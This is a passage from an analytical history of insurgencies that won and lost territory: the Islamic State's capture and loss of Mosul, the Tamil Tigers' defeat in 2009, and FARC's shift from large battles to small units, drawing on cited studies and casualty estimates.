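| 2009–2012 | 1,000–2,000 each year | Hiding, killing opponents, recruiting |
| 2013 | 6,000–7,000 | Capturing towns in Iraq and Syria |
| 2014 | 20,000–31,500 | Governing Mosul and much else |

In a 2010 plan, the survivors' leaders called for nine bullets for Iraqi "apostates" to every one for the Americans. They wanted members to kill Sunnis who joined the army or police, attack bases to tie troops down, and assassinate officers, engineers and trainers whom the government would struggle to replace. McCants and Whiteside count at least a thousand deaths among tribesmen linked to the Awakening. The group also bribed tribal leaders, took sides in their feuds, and freed thousands of prisoners in more than a dozen jailbreaks.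 Its new leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, purged men he distrusted and promoted former members of Saddam Hussein's army and security services.

Whiteside (2016), in *The Islamic State and the Return of Revolutionary Warfare*, argues that the defeat of the Awakening was the key to the Islamic State's later control of most Sunni areas. This argument fits Mao's view that guerrillas must set up their own local authorities before they can have a base. McCants and Whiteside think the group got its idea of withdrawing and returning partly from Mao.

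The assassinations probably do not fully explain the group's recovery, because two outside events also helped. American troops left Iraq at the end of 2011, and Syria's slide into civil war gave the group a sanctuary across the border. It sent men there, was fighting in the open again by 2012, and captured cities in 2013. One or two thousand hidden fighters could hardly have done that with the American army still in the country. Like the Chinese Communists after 1936, the group had kept its organisation alive long enough to use an opportunity that others had created.

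### Four days in June

Before dawn on 6 June 2014, convoys of pickup trucks drove out of the desert near the Syrian border and shot their way through Mosul's two-man checkpoints. One of the attackers later told a friend that they had hoped to hold one neighbourhood for a few hours. Four days later they controlled the city, which had about two million people.

In a Reuters investigation, Parker, Coles and Salman (2014) reconstructed how this happened. The attackers grew to more than 2,000 over the following days, with help from cells already hidden in the city and from residents who hated the security forces. The government had close to 25,000 soldiers and police there on paper, but several local officials put the real number at 10,000 at best. The brigade on the first line of defence had about 500 of its 2,500 men. Some of the missing were "ghost soldiers", who gave their officers half their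 pay and stayed at home. Most of the tanks had gone to Anbar, the desert province to the south-west, and Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki turned down Kurdish offers of troops.

On 9 June a water tanker full of explosives blew up at a hotel that the police were using as a battle post. That evening the two most senior generals withdrew across the Tigris to the east bank. Soldiers assumed that their commanders had fled, and most of the army division in the east deserted within hours.

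The literature review *Factors behind the fall of Mosul to ISIL (Daesh) in 2014* (Strachan, 2017) found general agreement that the failings of the Iraqi forces mattered more than the ferocity of the attackers. Some accounts put the attacking force as low as 1,500, according to The National's *The rise and fall of ISIS, 10 years on*.

The Islamic State had done roughly what Mao recommended. Hidden cells prepared for the attack, and a force then gathered quickly against a weak point. But the government's army had largely dissolved, so the group had not needed an army that could beat it and had yet to face troops who would stay and fight.

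### What the city brought and what it cost

The group had long relied on extortion, but in Mosul and its other towns it could collect money openly. START lists taxes on residents, charges on businesses and passing lorries, and the sale of antiquities. Captured oil fields were a major source of income, bringing in up to $2 million a day. This income mattered more because the group had no significant state sponsor. In 2012 the US Treasury accused Iran's intelligence ministry of giving it money and arms, but did not specify dates or amounts.

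Recruits came quickly. In September 2014 the CIA raised its estimate of the group's fighters from at least 10,000 to between 20,000 and 31,500, according to MPR News' *CIA doubles its estimate of Islamic State fighters in Iraq and Syria* (2014). A spokesperson attributed the increase partly to stronger recruitment since June, after the group's victories and its declaration of a caliphate (a government claiming authority over all Muslims). Better intelligence also explained some of the rise, so the number of fighters had not necessarily doubled over the summer. The CIA's director, John Brennan, later estimated that at least 20,000 people from more than 90 countries had gone to join the group, according to Fox News' *CIA chief says ISIS has snowballed*.

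Baghdadi presented himself as caliph at Mosul's al-Nuri Mosque in July 2014. START lists more than thirty groups that pledged allegiance or support to the Islamic State in 2014 and 2015, including Boko Haram in Nigeria. They probably would not have done so if the Islamic State had been a few hundred men in hiding.

The group had power by the definition used here. It appointed governors, ran councils for justice and finance, and provided basic services. Brookings (2014) judged this second attempt at a state more sustainable than the first, but expected foreign intervention to be a serious challenge.

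American aircraft had already started bombing the group in August 2014, and in September the United States announced a coalition of sixty members. Air strikes work far better against oil wells, convoys and headquarters in known places than against ten men hidden in a farmhouse. The group lost heavily that autumn and winter when it attacked Kobane, a Kurdish town in Syria, with massed troops under American bombing. Iraqi forces then retook Tikrit, Ramadi and Fallujah, in that order, before turning to Mosul.

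The claim to statehood also made it harder for the group to leave Mosul. Abandoning the city where he had first appeared as caliph would have embarrassed Baghdadi more than abandoning a village embarrasses a guerrilla leader. In May 2016 the group's spokesman, Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, prepared followers for the loss of all their cities and told them that defeat meant losing the will to fight. But that November, with Iraqi troops already in Mosul's outskirts, Baghdadi called on the fighters there to defend the city to the death.

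### The battle

The Iraqi advance began on 16 October 2016. Spencer and Geroux (2021), in a case study for the Modern War Institute at West Point, count over 100,000 attackers, including Iraqi soldiers and police, Kurdish forces, militias and the foreign coalition. They put the defenders at 3,000 to 12,000, a ratio of between 8 to 1 and 33 to 1.

Far fewer people fought at any one time. *Defeat by Annihilation*, an article that West Point's Combating Terrorism Center published during the battle, estimates that 450 to 850 defenders were in action at any moment in the eastern half of the city, against at most 6,000 Iraqi combat troops. It concludes that the attackers never overwhelmingly outnumbered the defenders at the point of contact. Six thousand attackers would outnumber even 850 defenders by about seven to one, but the Iraqi columns coordinated poorly, and the defenders could mostly concentrate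 on the one that pressed hardest, the American-trained Counter-Terrorism Service.

The group defended a stronghold but spread its men out inside it. Squads of four or five held positions every few hundred metres and drew on hidden stocks of ammunition. They knocked holes through the walls of adjoining houses so they could move unseen by aircraft. This is close to the middle of Biddle's scale, where fighters defend ground but stay under cover.

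The Islamic State's most effective weapon was the suicide car bomb. Spencer and Geroux count 482 such attacks over the battle, many of them guided by small drones that filmed the streets ahead. In early December an Iraqi armoured column reached the Tigris, but counter-attacks caused more than a hundred casualties and it had to wait for rescue. Iraqi troops learned to block side streets with earth and wrecked cars, and aircraft broke all five bridges so that car bombs from workshops in the west could not reach the east.

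The Iraqis took the east by 24 January 2017, attacked the west in February, and finished surrounding it on 19 March. In Tikrit, Ramadi and Fallujah, some defenders had escaped to territory the group still held nearby, but *Defeat by Annihilation* points out that those in Mosul had no such sanctuary. The last months of fighting were in the Old City, whose alleys were too narrow for vehicles. On 21 June the defenders blew up the al-Nuri Mosque, and on 9 July Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi declared victory.

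The Iraqi government had expected the fight to last three months. It lasted nearly nine, or 266 days from the first advance to Abadi's announcement. Spencer and Geroux give 252 days, perhaps counting from the entry into the city. They put the Counter-Terrorism Service's loss rate at about half and say that as many as 8,200 Iraqi troops may have died. Other estimates are nearer 1,500 dead, so the larger number may include the wounded.

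Estimates of civilian deaths vary even more.

- The coalition accepted responsibility for only 326, a number that Amnesty International's *Iraq* (2017) condemned as far too low.
- The United Nations counted at least 2,521 civilians killed by either side.
- The Associated Press put the total at 9,000 to 11,000, with at least 3,200 dead from Iraqi or coalition fire, as The Times of Israel's *9,000-plus died in battle for Mosul* reported.

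The first and last of these counts are closer than they look, since the coalition counted only people it admitted killing. Even so, 3,200 is about ten times 326. The Associated Press worked partly from a list of 9,606 names kept in the city. It attributed about a third of the deaths to the Islamic State, according to Middle East Eye's *As many as 11,000 dead in Mosul*. The Associated Press count is probably the best of the three, because the United Nations included only deaths it could verify and the coalition had few people on the ground to check its strikes.

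The battle damaged or destroyed some 40,000 buildings. According to the Modern War Institute, each precise strike did limited damage, but the attackers needed so many that the strikes slowed the advance and added to the destruction.

### Fallujah, and whether cities always fall

Zarqawi's men had already helped defend Fallujah, a city west of Baghdad. US Marines attacked it in April 2004 after a mob there killed four American contractors. Iraqi politicians protested at the civilian deaths, and within weeks Washington called off the assault. Insurgents ran the city for the next six months.

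The Americans returned in November with more than 10,000 troops, after most residents had left. They controlled nearly all of Fallujah within about ten days, though fighting went on until late December. They lost around a hundred men and killed well over a thousand insurgents. But many fighters had left before the assault, probably including Zarqawi. While the Marines were fighting in Fallujah, insurgents in Mosul overran police stations and most of the city's police deserted. Violence in Iraq kept rising for more than two years. In January 2014 the group and its allies took Fallujah again and held it until June 2016.

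The insurgents who left Fallujah in 2004 did more for their cause than those who stayed, which was possible because the insurgency did not depend on the city. By 2016 the Islamic State had put much of its money, men and reputation into Mosul, so losing that city hurt it far more than losing Fallujah had hurt the earlier insurgency.

Spencer and Geroux find that defenders of cities lose more often than not, but there are exceptions. Fallujah did not fall in April 2004, and Kurdish defenders held Kobane with American air support. Defenders seem to hold out only when the attacker loses the will to go on or when they have outside help. In Mosul the Islamic State had neither advantage. Spencer and Geroux think that from mid-December 2016 it was trying to inflict enough casualties to make the coalition give up. Iraqi commanders paused to rest their units and then resumed the attack, since the Iraqi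 government could hardly abandon its second city as France had abandoned Indochina.

A few thousand defenders tied down Iraq's best troops for nine months and made the attackers use so many precision weapons that the American stockpile ran dangerously low. It is less clear what the defenders gained. They may have given comrades elsewhere time to rebuild hidden cells, but those cells were at work before the battle began. In October 2016 Iraqi officials were already reporting new recruitment among displaced people north of Baghdad. The group lost thousands of fighters in the defence, including many it could not replace, and the people it claimed to govern suffered much of the destruction. The Tamil Tigers defended a homeland in Sri Lanka for far longer and also lost it.

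### Back to small cells

After Mosul the group mostly stopped fighting to the last man. It gave up Tal Afar in August 2017 with little resistance. In Raqqa, its Syrian capital, foreign fighters fought hard for four months, but hundreds of Syrian members left under a deal in October. By November it had lost the Euphrates towns of Mayadin, Abu Kamal and al-Qaim, where many officials had expected a long defence.

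Hassan thinks the group planned this to save men. In September 2017 an article in al-Naba argued against further long battles in cities, because enemy infantry served mainly to draw fighters into the open for aircraft to hit. Another article, in October, compared the situation to the spring of 2008. These articles are weak evidence on their own, because any beaten army would prefer to call its retreat a strategy, and Hassan grants that lost morale and broken chains of command explain some of the flight. The better evidence is that the group had started to change its tactics before Mosul fell. From early 2016 small units were raiding towns it had lost and leaving before aircraft could arrive. In Diyala, a province it never overran, attacks in June 2017 were about as frequent as in 2013.

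Not all of the group's members escaped. In early 2019 the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led force with American support, surrounded the group's last territory at Baghouz, a village on the Euphrates near the Iraqi border. Tens of thousands of people surrendered, including several thousand fighters. The Syrian Democratic Forces announced the end of the caliphate on 23 March. American commandos found Baghdadi in north-western Syria that October, and he blew himself up.

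The group has lived in small cells since then. Its largest operation came in January 2022, when it attacked a prison in the Syrian city of Hasaka and fought there for more than a week before losing. The United Nations experts who monitor sanctions against it estimated that it still had thousands of members in Iraq and Syria in 2023. They said it hid among local people and chose battles likely to bring it few losses, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Experts*. By mid-2024 they had lowered their estimate to between 1,500 and 3,000 fighters, which is close to START's figure for the group's years in hiding before 2013.

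The fall of the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024 gave the group a new opportunity, but it has made only modest use of it. UN experts later reported more than 90 attacks across Syria, according to Long War Journal's *UN report shows Islamic State and Al Qaeda exploiting post-Assad chaos*. Most were on the Syrian Democratic Forces in the north-east, where about 400 of the group's fighters remained active. The group also tried to stir up sectarian hatred and recruited some soldiers of the old regime. In March 2025 it lost its deputy leader in Iraq, which the UN Security Council's *Thirty-sixth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025) calls a major setback.

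The Islamic State still has money and people who manage it. In March 2026 the Security Council's sanctions committee added two more Iraqis to its list for alleged links to the group's finances, according to Security Council Report (2026), an independent organisation that follows the Council. The United Nations Secretary-General wrote in early 2026 that the threat from the group had increased steadily, but he was describing its branches in several regions, and the monitors find the danger greatest in parts of Africa. In Iraq and Syria the group can ambush, bomb, assassinate and recruit, but it cannot hold a town or tax one openly.

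The Washington Institute's *Revisiting the Islamic State's 2011-2014 Reemergence* argues that the Islamic State may be unable to break out as widely as it once did, because governments have clamped down on foreign fighters and conditions in Iraq and Syria have changed. The record so far supports this. The group took Mosul a little over six years after it broke up its units in 2008, but in the nine years since it gave up the towns on the Euphrates, it has not taken another city in either country.

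## The Tamil Tigers, 1983–2009: an insurgent army with a homeland to defend

In their last war, the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, usually called the Tamil Tigers, fought a much larger Sri Lankan army for one piece of ground after another until May 2009, when they had none left and nearly all their leaders were dead. They did not manage to go back to small cells, as the Islamic State twice did after losing its territory.

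The Tigers wanted Eelam, a separate state in the north and east of Sri Lanka for the island's Tamils, who make up about 15 per cent of the population. After independence from Britain in 1948, governments that relied on the Sinhalese majority made Sinhala the only official language and kept many Tamils out of universities and state jobs. Several armed Tamil groups formed in the 1970s. Velupillai Prabhakaran, who took over one as a teenager, turned it into the Tigers.

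### From forty men to a government

The Tigers had barely 40 members and 25 weapons in 1983, according to *Sri Lanka's Ethnic Conflict* (Mehta, 2010), a retired Indian general's account of the war. On 23 July that year they killed 13 soldiers. Sinhalese mobs then murdered hundreds of Tamils, perhaps thousands, and young Tamils rushed to join the Tigers and other armed groups. India, which has tens of millions of Tamils in its southern state of Tamil Nadu, gave the groups training, weapons and shelter.

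By 1987 the Sri Lankan army was winning and closing in on Jaffna, the main Tamil city. India pressed the government into an accord and sent peacekeepers, who were fighting the Tigers within months. The Tigers tried to hold Jaffna but lost it in a few weeks. They then scattered into the Vanni, the jungle country south of the Jaffna peninsula, and ambushed Indian patrols for more than two years. About 1,200 Indian soldiers were killed before India withdrew in March 1990.

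The Tigers took over Jaffna and ruled it until the Sri Lankan army recaptured the city in late 1995. They retreated to the Vanni once again, this time with their forces largely intact and with much of the city's population, whom they had ordered to leave. In July 1996 they overran the army's base at Mullaitivu, on the north-east coast. Victories like this supplied many of their weapons. Mehta writes that by the late 1990s nearly two-thirds of the Tigers' heavy equipment had come from the Sri Lankan army.

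Small Wars Journal's *Can the Sri Lanka Army be Described as a Counterinsurgency Force?* describes how the Tigers collected taxes and ran police, courts, public services and development projects in the areas they held. The government in Colombo kept paying many of the teachers and doctors there. Tamils abroad sent money, and the Tigers also smuggled arms and other goods. Mehta cites estimates of their yearly income that range from $50 million to $300 million. The Tigers built a navy, the Sea Tigers, whose suicide boats rammed government ships, and later a tiny air force.

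It is hard to judge how much of this rested on consent. The Tigers killed Tamil rivals and conscripted children, and Marks notes in *Sri Lanka* that a substantial proportion of the island's Tamils lived in government areas throughout the war. He thinks the Tigers' rule continued to depend on coercion, so he doubted that people would mobilise to defend it.

### Elephant Pass

A narrow neck of land called Elephant Pass joins the Jaffna peninsula to the rest of the island. The army had a large fortified base there, which the Tigers had failed to take in 1991. In March 2000 the Tigers landed troops on the coast behind the base, cut its road to Jaffna and then captured the wells that supplied its drinking water. The army abandoned the base in April.

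Mehta calls this a disaster reminiscent of Dien Bien Phu. Like Giap, the Tigers cut off a garrison's supplies before defeating it. But most of the soldiers could retreat towards Jaffna, and the government could not leave the country as the French had. It rushed in new weapons from abroad and kept Jaffna, where it supplied some 40,000 troops by sea and air.

Elephant Pass was the high point of the Tigers' conventional strength. In 2001 they beat back an army attempt to retake it and raided Colombo's airport, and Sri Lanka's economy shrank that year. In February 2002 the government signed a Norwegian-brokered ceasefire that in practice left the Tigers governing a large part of the north and east, with Kilinochchi in the Vanni as their capital. They had power by the definition used here, though no country recognised their state.

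The Tigers survived from 1987 to 1990 by hiding in the jungle, then used a regular army with artillery to take the ground they governed. In 2002 it would have been reasonable to think that Prabhakaran had followed Mao's advice to move from guerrilla to regular warfare.

### Four losses before the last battle

The first blow came from inside the movement in March 2004, when the eastern commander, known as Colonel Karuna, broke away, complaining that northerners dominated the Tigers. Mehta says 6,000 fighters left with him, while Niel Smith, an American officer whose article the Tamil website Sangam reprints, counts several hundred experienced ones. They may be counting different groups, since Karuna sent most of his force home when Prabhakaran attacked it, and only a smaller group later worked with the government. The Tigers lost their main recruiting ground, and the army gained a man who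 knew their bases and hideouts.

The second loss was money and arms. Western governments had tolerated much of the Tigers' fundraising, but the United States banned the group in 1997, Britain in 2001, and Canada and the European Union in 2006, the year after the Tigers assassinated Sri Lanka's foreign minister, himself a Tamil. The Tigers also stored arms on ships far offshore and brought them in on small boats. By Mehta's count, the navy sank or captured 11 of these ships between 2006 and 2008, with more than 10,000 tonnes of cargo. The ships had carried 80,000 artillery rounds, 100,000 mortar shells and anti-aircraft missiles. The navy also built hundreds of small, fast boats to swarm the Sea Tigers nearer the coast.

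Unlike Giap, the Tigers had no friendly neighbour to supply them by road, so once the government's navy controlled the sea, they could not replace the shells they fired. They also ran out of anti-aircraft missiles, which left government aircraft free to bomb them.

The third was the growth of the army. Mahinda Rajapaksa narrowly won the presidential election of November 2005, largely because the Tigers had told Tamils to boycott it. *How Sri Lanka Won the War* (The Diplomat, 2015) points out that his predecessors had mostly used the army to push the Tigers into negotiations. In 2006 the retired Indian general A. S. Kalkat still said the army could not win. Rajapaksa came to want the Tigers destroyed. Mehta suspects that this aim became firm only as they weakened, because the northern offensive started as an attempt to open a road to Jaffna.

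The Sri Lankan army recruited 80,000 men and doubled to about 200,000, by Mehta's count. China replaced the Western aid that came with human rights conditions, and shielded Sri Lanka at the United Nations. General Sarath Fonseka, the army commander, gave younger officers more freedom and trained small teams to slip through the Tigers' lines, attack from behind and call in artillery. According to The Sunday Times of Colombo, he later said that his army had fought like guerrillas while the Tigers responded like a conventional army.

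Lalwani (2017) argues in *Size Still Matters* that writers on the war have made too much of tactics and leadership, and that superiority in men and equipment remains essential in fights against insurgents and is at times the most important factor. The Tigers had routed the same army when it was half the size, which gives his argument some support. But Karuna's defection and the naval campaign had also made the Tigers smaller and poorer, so the effects of the army's growth and the Tigers' decline are hard to separate.

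The fourth loss, and the only one entirely under Prabhakaran's control, was the decision to defend ground.

### Kilinochchi and the beach

Fighting became widespread in July 2006, after the Tigers blocked a water channel in the east that farmers in government areas relied on. By July 2007 the army had driven them out of the east. The Tigers gave up Thoppigala, their biggest base there, after little fighting, and then had to face the army in the north.

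Government columns advanced into the Vanni from several sides, so the Tigers could not move reserves from one front to another. At first the army gained only 8 km in eight months along the west coast road. The Tigers dug ditches and raised long earth banks, and around Kilinochchi they joined these to the reservoirs in three lines of defence. Once the army took Pooneryn, on the coast to the north-west, in November 2008, it could attack Kilinochchi from several directions. It entered the town on 2 January 2009, after the Tigers had pulled out, and by the end of the month it also held Elephant Pass and Mullaitivu.

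Around this time, according to Mehta, Prabhakaran told his intelligence chief that three-quarters of the Tigers' strength was gone and that they must hold on until foreign governments stopped the war. Some commanders asked to withdraw, but he refused. The Tigers then lost 623 fighters, including the commander of the northern front, in a failed counter-attack.

The Tigers' territory shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres to a strip of beach between a lagoon and the sea. Prabhakaran did not try to scatter until 17 May. He planned to cross the lagoon with one group and disperse in the east while a second group surrendered and a third covered the escape. Soldiers killed him and 17 other senior leaders within about two days. They also killed the group that was trying to surrender, apparently under white flags.

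The defence ministry said that it had killed 22,000 Tigers since July 2006, that at least 9,000 more had surrendered, and that it had lost about 5,400 troops. The total of at least 31,000 Tigers is about twice the number Mehta thinks they had when the war resumed. Last-minute conscription may account for some of the difference, and the ministry may also have counted civilians as fighters.

### The civilian dead

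As the Tigers retreated, they took the population with them. Mehta puts the number at 300,000. Marks gives 30,000, which is far too low, since well over 200,000 people came out into government camps. The Tigers used these civilians as labourers, recruits and shields, and shot people who tried to leave. The army fired artillery into areas the government had told civilians were safe.

- A United Nations count, made before the fighting ended, came to about 7,000 civilians dead between January and May 2009.
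- The government later accepted a figure of about 9,000.
- A panel of experts reporting to the UN Secretary-General in 2011 thought that as many as 40,000 deaths could not be ruled out.

The first number is surely too low, because it leaves out the last days, when the shelling was heaviest and almost no independent observers were there to count. The third is an upper estimate and rests on incomplete evidence. *The Taming of the Tigers* (Beehner, Collins and colleagues, 2017), a study for West Point's Modern War Institute that draws on interviews with people on both sides, reports that tens of thousands died and that the government's estimates vastly understate the toll.

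They also conclude that overwhelming force can defeat an insurgency when the public supports its use, foreigners have little influence, or the terrain is suitable, as on an island. Smith disagrees with people who credit the victory to brutality. He argues that both sides had been ruthless since the 1980s, and that the government won because by 2007 it had far more resources. This seems the better reading, because similar ruthlessness had failed the army for two decades. Indifference to civilian deaths did matter at the end, however, because a government more sensitive to foreign pressure might have accepted a ceasefire and let the Tigers' leaders live.

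### Would guerrilla war have saved them?

Many people who studied the Tigers think their leader, Prabhakaran, was wrong to fight a conventional war. Rohan Gunaratna, a Sri Lankan terrorism researcher, told the Sri Lankan news service Ada Derana that Prabhakaran's first strategic mistake was to turn a guerrilla and terrorist group into a conventional army. Hariharan, the former intelligence chief of the Indian peacekeepers, called him a guerrilla leader who never mastered conventional war. Mehta thinks Prabhakaran repeated his error of 1987, when he tried to hold Jaffna against the Indians.

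The war with India is the best evidence for this view. The Tigers lost Jaffna, scattered into the Vanni and outlasted a much bigger army. They later rebuilt their force and used it to capture Elephant Pass.

But India was fighting abroad and could leave, and Sri Lanka's president at the time, Ranasinghe Premadasa, wanted the Indians gone so badly that he secretly sent the Tigers weapons. In 2008 no government was helping the Tigers. India had banned them in 1992, after they murdered its former prime minister Rajiv Gandhi, so they could no longer rest and train in Tamil Nadu, and the navy was patrolling the water between there and Sri Lanka. An army of 200,000 could also search the jungle far more thoroughly than earlier armies had.

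The population was a second difficulty. Guerrillas in the Vanni would have needed villagers to feed and hide them, and the villagers were on the move with the Tigers. If Prabhakaran had left them behind, the army would probably have held them in camps and looked for Tigers among them, as it did anyway. Keeping them close tied his fighters to a slow crowd that needed food and shelter, but he may also have thought it was the best way to make foreign governments intervene.

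That hope was more reasonable than it looks now. India had stepped in when the army was about to take Jaffna in 1987, and in 2009 the Tigers were waiting for an Indian general election that might bring in a friendlier government. The results on 16 May disappointed them, and they tried to break out the next day.

The leadership also could not easily give up the land. The Tigers claimed to be the government of Eelam, and their taxes, courts and recruitment all depended on governing it. When they gave up Jaffna in 1995, they could retreat to the Vanni and go on governing there. By 2008 they were defending the Vanni itself, and retreating again would have meant going back to being a hunted band. A reviewer in Colombo Telegraph faulted one book on the Tigers for never asking whether they should have abandoned conventional warfare. Few writers who do raise the question say when Prabhakaran should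 have done it.

The best time to disperse was probably 2007 or early 2008, while the army was still advancing slowly and the Tigers still had most of their fighters. Small groups in the forests of the north and east might then have kept the organisation alive for years, even with Karuna's men helping to hunt them. But they would not have held Kilinochchi or any other town, and the Tigers would probably have lost their state.

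### Strength and the response to it

*How Insurgencies End* (2010), a RAND study of 89 cases, uses the Tigers to illustrate the idea that military strength can hurt an insurgency. In the wars with a clear winner, groups rated high in strength won four and lost six, while those rated medium and those rated low each won half. RAND suggests two reasons. A strong group may grow overconfident, as the Tigers did when they walked out of peace talks in 2003 although they already governed themselves. And a government that ignored a distant rebellion may make a real effort once it fears for its own survival. RAND cites Colombia as another case of a government renewing its campaign after an insurgency became powerful.

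The numbers only weakly support this. RAND calls the ratings perhaps the most subjective part of its study, and if one of those ten wars had gone the other way, the strongest groups would also have won half. By RAND's rule of thumb, a gap of less than about 20 per cent may be chance. Strong groups may also face strong governments more often, since weak groups tend to fight in failing states, where the government is weak too.

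In Sri Lanka, the timing of the army's expansion fits the Tigers' overconfidence better than the government's alarm at their strength. When the Tigers were at their most dangerous, after Elephant Pass, the government bought weapons but then agreed to a ceasefire on terms that favoured them. The army's great expansion came only after Karuna had left and the Tigers were already weaker, and it was provoked by their continued attacks. In April 2006 a suicide bomber badly wounded Fonseka, and in December another tried to kill the defence secretary, the president's brother. Mehta thinks these two failed assassinations spurred the army's transformation. If the Tigers had stayed quiet behind the ceasefire lines, Rajapaksa would have had a harder time justifying the war to foreign governments, and probably to Sinhalese voters as well.

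RAND finished its study as the war ended and expected the conflict to continue in some form, most likely through at least one splinter group or some hidden cells. No such group or cells have had much effect. The Tigers' last stand had brought together on one beach almost everyone who could have rebuilt the movement. The army has also stayed in the Tamil provinces, where E-International Relations' *Military Governance in Post-War Sri Lanka* describes it as still an instrument for controlling territory more than a decade after the war.

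## FARC in Colombia, 1964–2016: five decades and a settlement

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC, from its Spanish initials), a communist guerrilla movement, fought the Colombian state for 52 years, twice as long as the Tamil Tigers fought Sri Lanka's. It began by abandoning the land where its founders lived, and in 2016 it disarmed in exchange for a place in politics.

### Marquetalia

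From the late 1940s, Liberals and Conservatives killed perhaps 200,000 people in a conflict that Colombians call La Violencia. Communist peasants who had taken up arms during it settled in remote mountain valleys, where they handed out land, judged disputes and collected dues. Their opponents called these places "independent republics". According to *Guerrilla y población civil* (2020), an official history by the Centro Nacional de Memoria Histórica, they could exist mainly because the state was barely present there. Soldiers often never came, and those who did soon left.

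The valleys varied a good deal. In 1957, a guerrilla commission in Marquetalia, south-west of Bogotá, let each settler choose his own plot and shared out cattle, one head for every two settlers. In Riochiquito, the communists used violence, including murder, to drive out more than fifty large landowners.

The army attacked Marquetalia in May 1964, with American officers advising it. According to guerrilla accounts, 16,000 soldiers faced 48 fighters. General José Joaquín Matallana, who led a battalion there, recalled some twenty years later that there were about 2,000 soldiers and about 250 fighters. His figures are easier to believe, because FARC told its recruits the story of the 48 for decades. The Communist Party's claim that three guerrillas and more than 300 soldiers died needs the same caution.

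The fighters ambushed the troops on their way in, burned their own houses, abandoned their camps and then attacked the soldiers who occupied them. The army took the valley, but most of the fighters got away. In July, during the operation, they adopted an Agrarian Programme that demanded land for the peasants and a change of regime. Two years later they took the name FARC. Manuel Marulanda led the movement until he died in 2008.

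Marulanda and his followers had much less to lose by leaving than the Tigers, who chose to stand and fight for the Vanni. He had a few hundred followers and no capital or claim to statehood to protect. The attack even helped him politically. European intellectuals led by Jean-Paul Sartre protested against it, and FARC celebrated the anniversary of the attack every 27 May.

### Seventeen years without much money, then plenty

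Colombia suited fighters who kept moving. Three ranges of the Andes divide the country, and roughly half of it, to the east, is jungle and grassland with few roads. According to RAND, FARC stayed in remote districts for a long period, up to the early 1980s, without seriously threatening the government, which had neither the will nor the strength to destroy it. By then FARC probably had two or three thousand fighters, who lived largely on what farmers gave them or what they took.

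A small band could evidently last a long time on very little, but income mattered for growing into an army. FARC entered the drug trade around 1981, first by taxing buyers of coca, the crop used to make cocaine, and later by trading in it directly. RAND cites reports that the area planted with coca in Colombia grew by more than 300 per cent between 1993 and 2000.

FARC's other main source of money was ransom. Kidnappers seized about 3,000 people in Colombia in 2000, compared with a reported 243 in Nigeria, which had three times the population. FARC took some of them, while ordinary criminals and the National Liberation Army (ELN), a smaller left-wing guerrilla group, took many of the others. That year FARC also announced a "law" requiring anyone worth more than a million dollars to pay it a tax or risk being kidnapped.

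The Tamil Tigers' shells had to cross a sea that a navy could patrol, but FARC raised its money inside Colombia, so no foreign government could cut off its funding. That is probably a large part of why FARC kept growing after the Soviet Union collapsed, when rebels in El Salvador, who had relied on foreign backers, made peace.

The FARC's fundraising also made it enemies. Ranchers and drug traffickers whom the guerrillas taxed or kidnapped paid for paramilitary armies, which murdered thousands of people they took for sympathisers. The United States, which had shown little interest in the war before, became involved because of coca.

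During a ceasefire that began in 1984, FARC helped found a political party, the Patriotic Union. Paramilitaries, drug traffickers and members of the security forces murdered thousands of the party's members, including two presidential candidates. In December 1990 the army attacked Casa Verde, the mountain headquarters of FARC's leaders, who escaped much as they had from Marquetalia. These attacks gave FARC's commanders good reason to fear disarming.

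### Large battles and a borrowed territory

By the mid-1990s FARC was strong enough to mass hundreds of fighters against isolated posts. In August 1996 it overran the army base at Las Delicias, in the southern jungle, and captured about 60 soldiers. In March 1998, at El Billar, it destroyed much of a battalion trained to hunt guerrillas and killed more than 60 men. On 1 November that year a force of more than a thousand took Mitú, a provincial capital near the Brazilian border with no road to the rest of the country.

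FARC held Mitú for about three days, until the army flew troops to an airfield in Brazil and retook the town from there. Mitú was probably the best target in Colombia for a force trying to hold a town, since the government could reach it only by air or river, but FARC still had to leave. FARC had nothing like Giap's anti-aircraft guns. Its heaviest weapons were mostly home-made mortars that fired gas cylinders packed with explosive, and they were very inaccurate. In May 2002 one of the cylinders hit a church in Bojayá where villagers were sheltering and killed about 80 of them.

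FARC got its territory by negotiation instead. President Andrés Pastrana, who took office in August 1998, withdrew soldiers and police from five southern municipalities to hold peace talks there. The zone covered about 42,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Switzerland. FARC policed it, judged disputes and built roads, and used it to train recruits and hold hostages. The government counted 17,000 FARC fighters in 2001, close to the movement's peak. Some estimates reach 20,000.

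The talks produced almost nothing in three years. On 20 February 2002 FARC hijacked an airliner to kidnap a senator, and Pastrana ended the arrangement that night. FARC had governed the towns in the zone with the government's permission, and when that permission ended it left with little fighting rather than defend them.

### Back to small units

Pastrana had also used the three years to secure military aid. In 2000 he and President Clinton agreed on Plan Colombia, under which the United States eventually gave at least $4.9 billion in military support. Washington restricted its military aid to fighting drugs until the attacks of September 2001, after which it let Colombia use the aid against guerrillas as well. Álvaro Uribe, elected president in 2002, made defeating FARC his main aim. By RAND's figures, the army and police grew from 279,000 to 415,000 in under a decade.

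Helicopters helped the army counter FARC's large attacks by bringing help within hours to isolated posts that had once waited days. Aircraft that could see at night also caught columns of several hundred fighters on the move. FARC then split its columns into small camps under the trees, which were much harder to spot from the air. The army came to rely on informants, deserters and intercepted calls to locate the camps, and then on guided bombs to attack them.

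The leaders suffered most from this. In March 2008 Colombian aircraft bombed a camp just inside Ecuador and killed Raúl Reyes, one of the seven members of the Secretariat, FARC's top command. A few days later a bodyguard murdered another member and took his severed hand to the army to claim a reward. In July soldiers posing as aid workers entered a camp and flew out 15 hostages, including the former presidential candidate Ingrid Betancourt. The army killed FARC's best-known field commander in 2010 and Marulanda's successor, Alfonso Cano, in 2011.

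The government reported that FARC had shrunk from 17,000 fighters in 2001 to 8,000 in 2007. Desertion may be a better measure of its decline. The defence ministry counted more than 3,900 deserters between the start of 2007 and some point in 2008. The minister, Juan Manuel Santos, said that deserters now had 15 to 20 years of service on average, up from only a few among earlier deserters, though he had an interest in saying so. Figures for guerrillas killed are even less reliable, because a Colombian tribunal later found that soldiers had murdered at least 6,402 civilians between 2002 and 2008 and passed them off as combat deaths.

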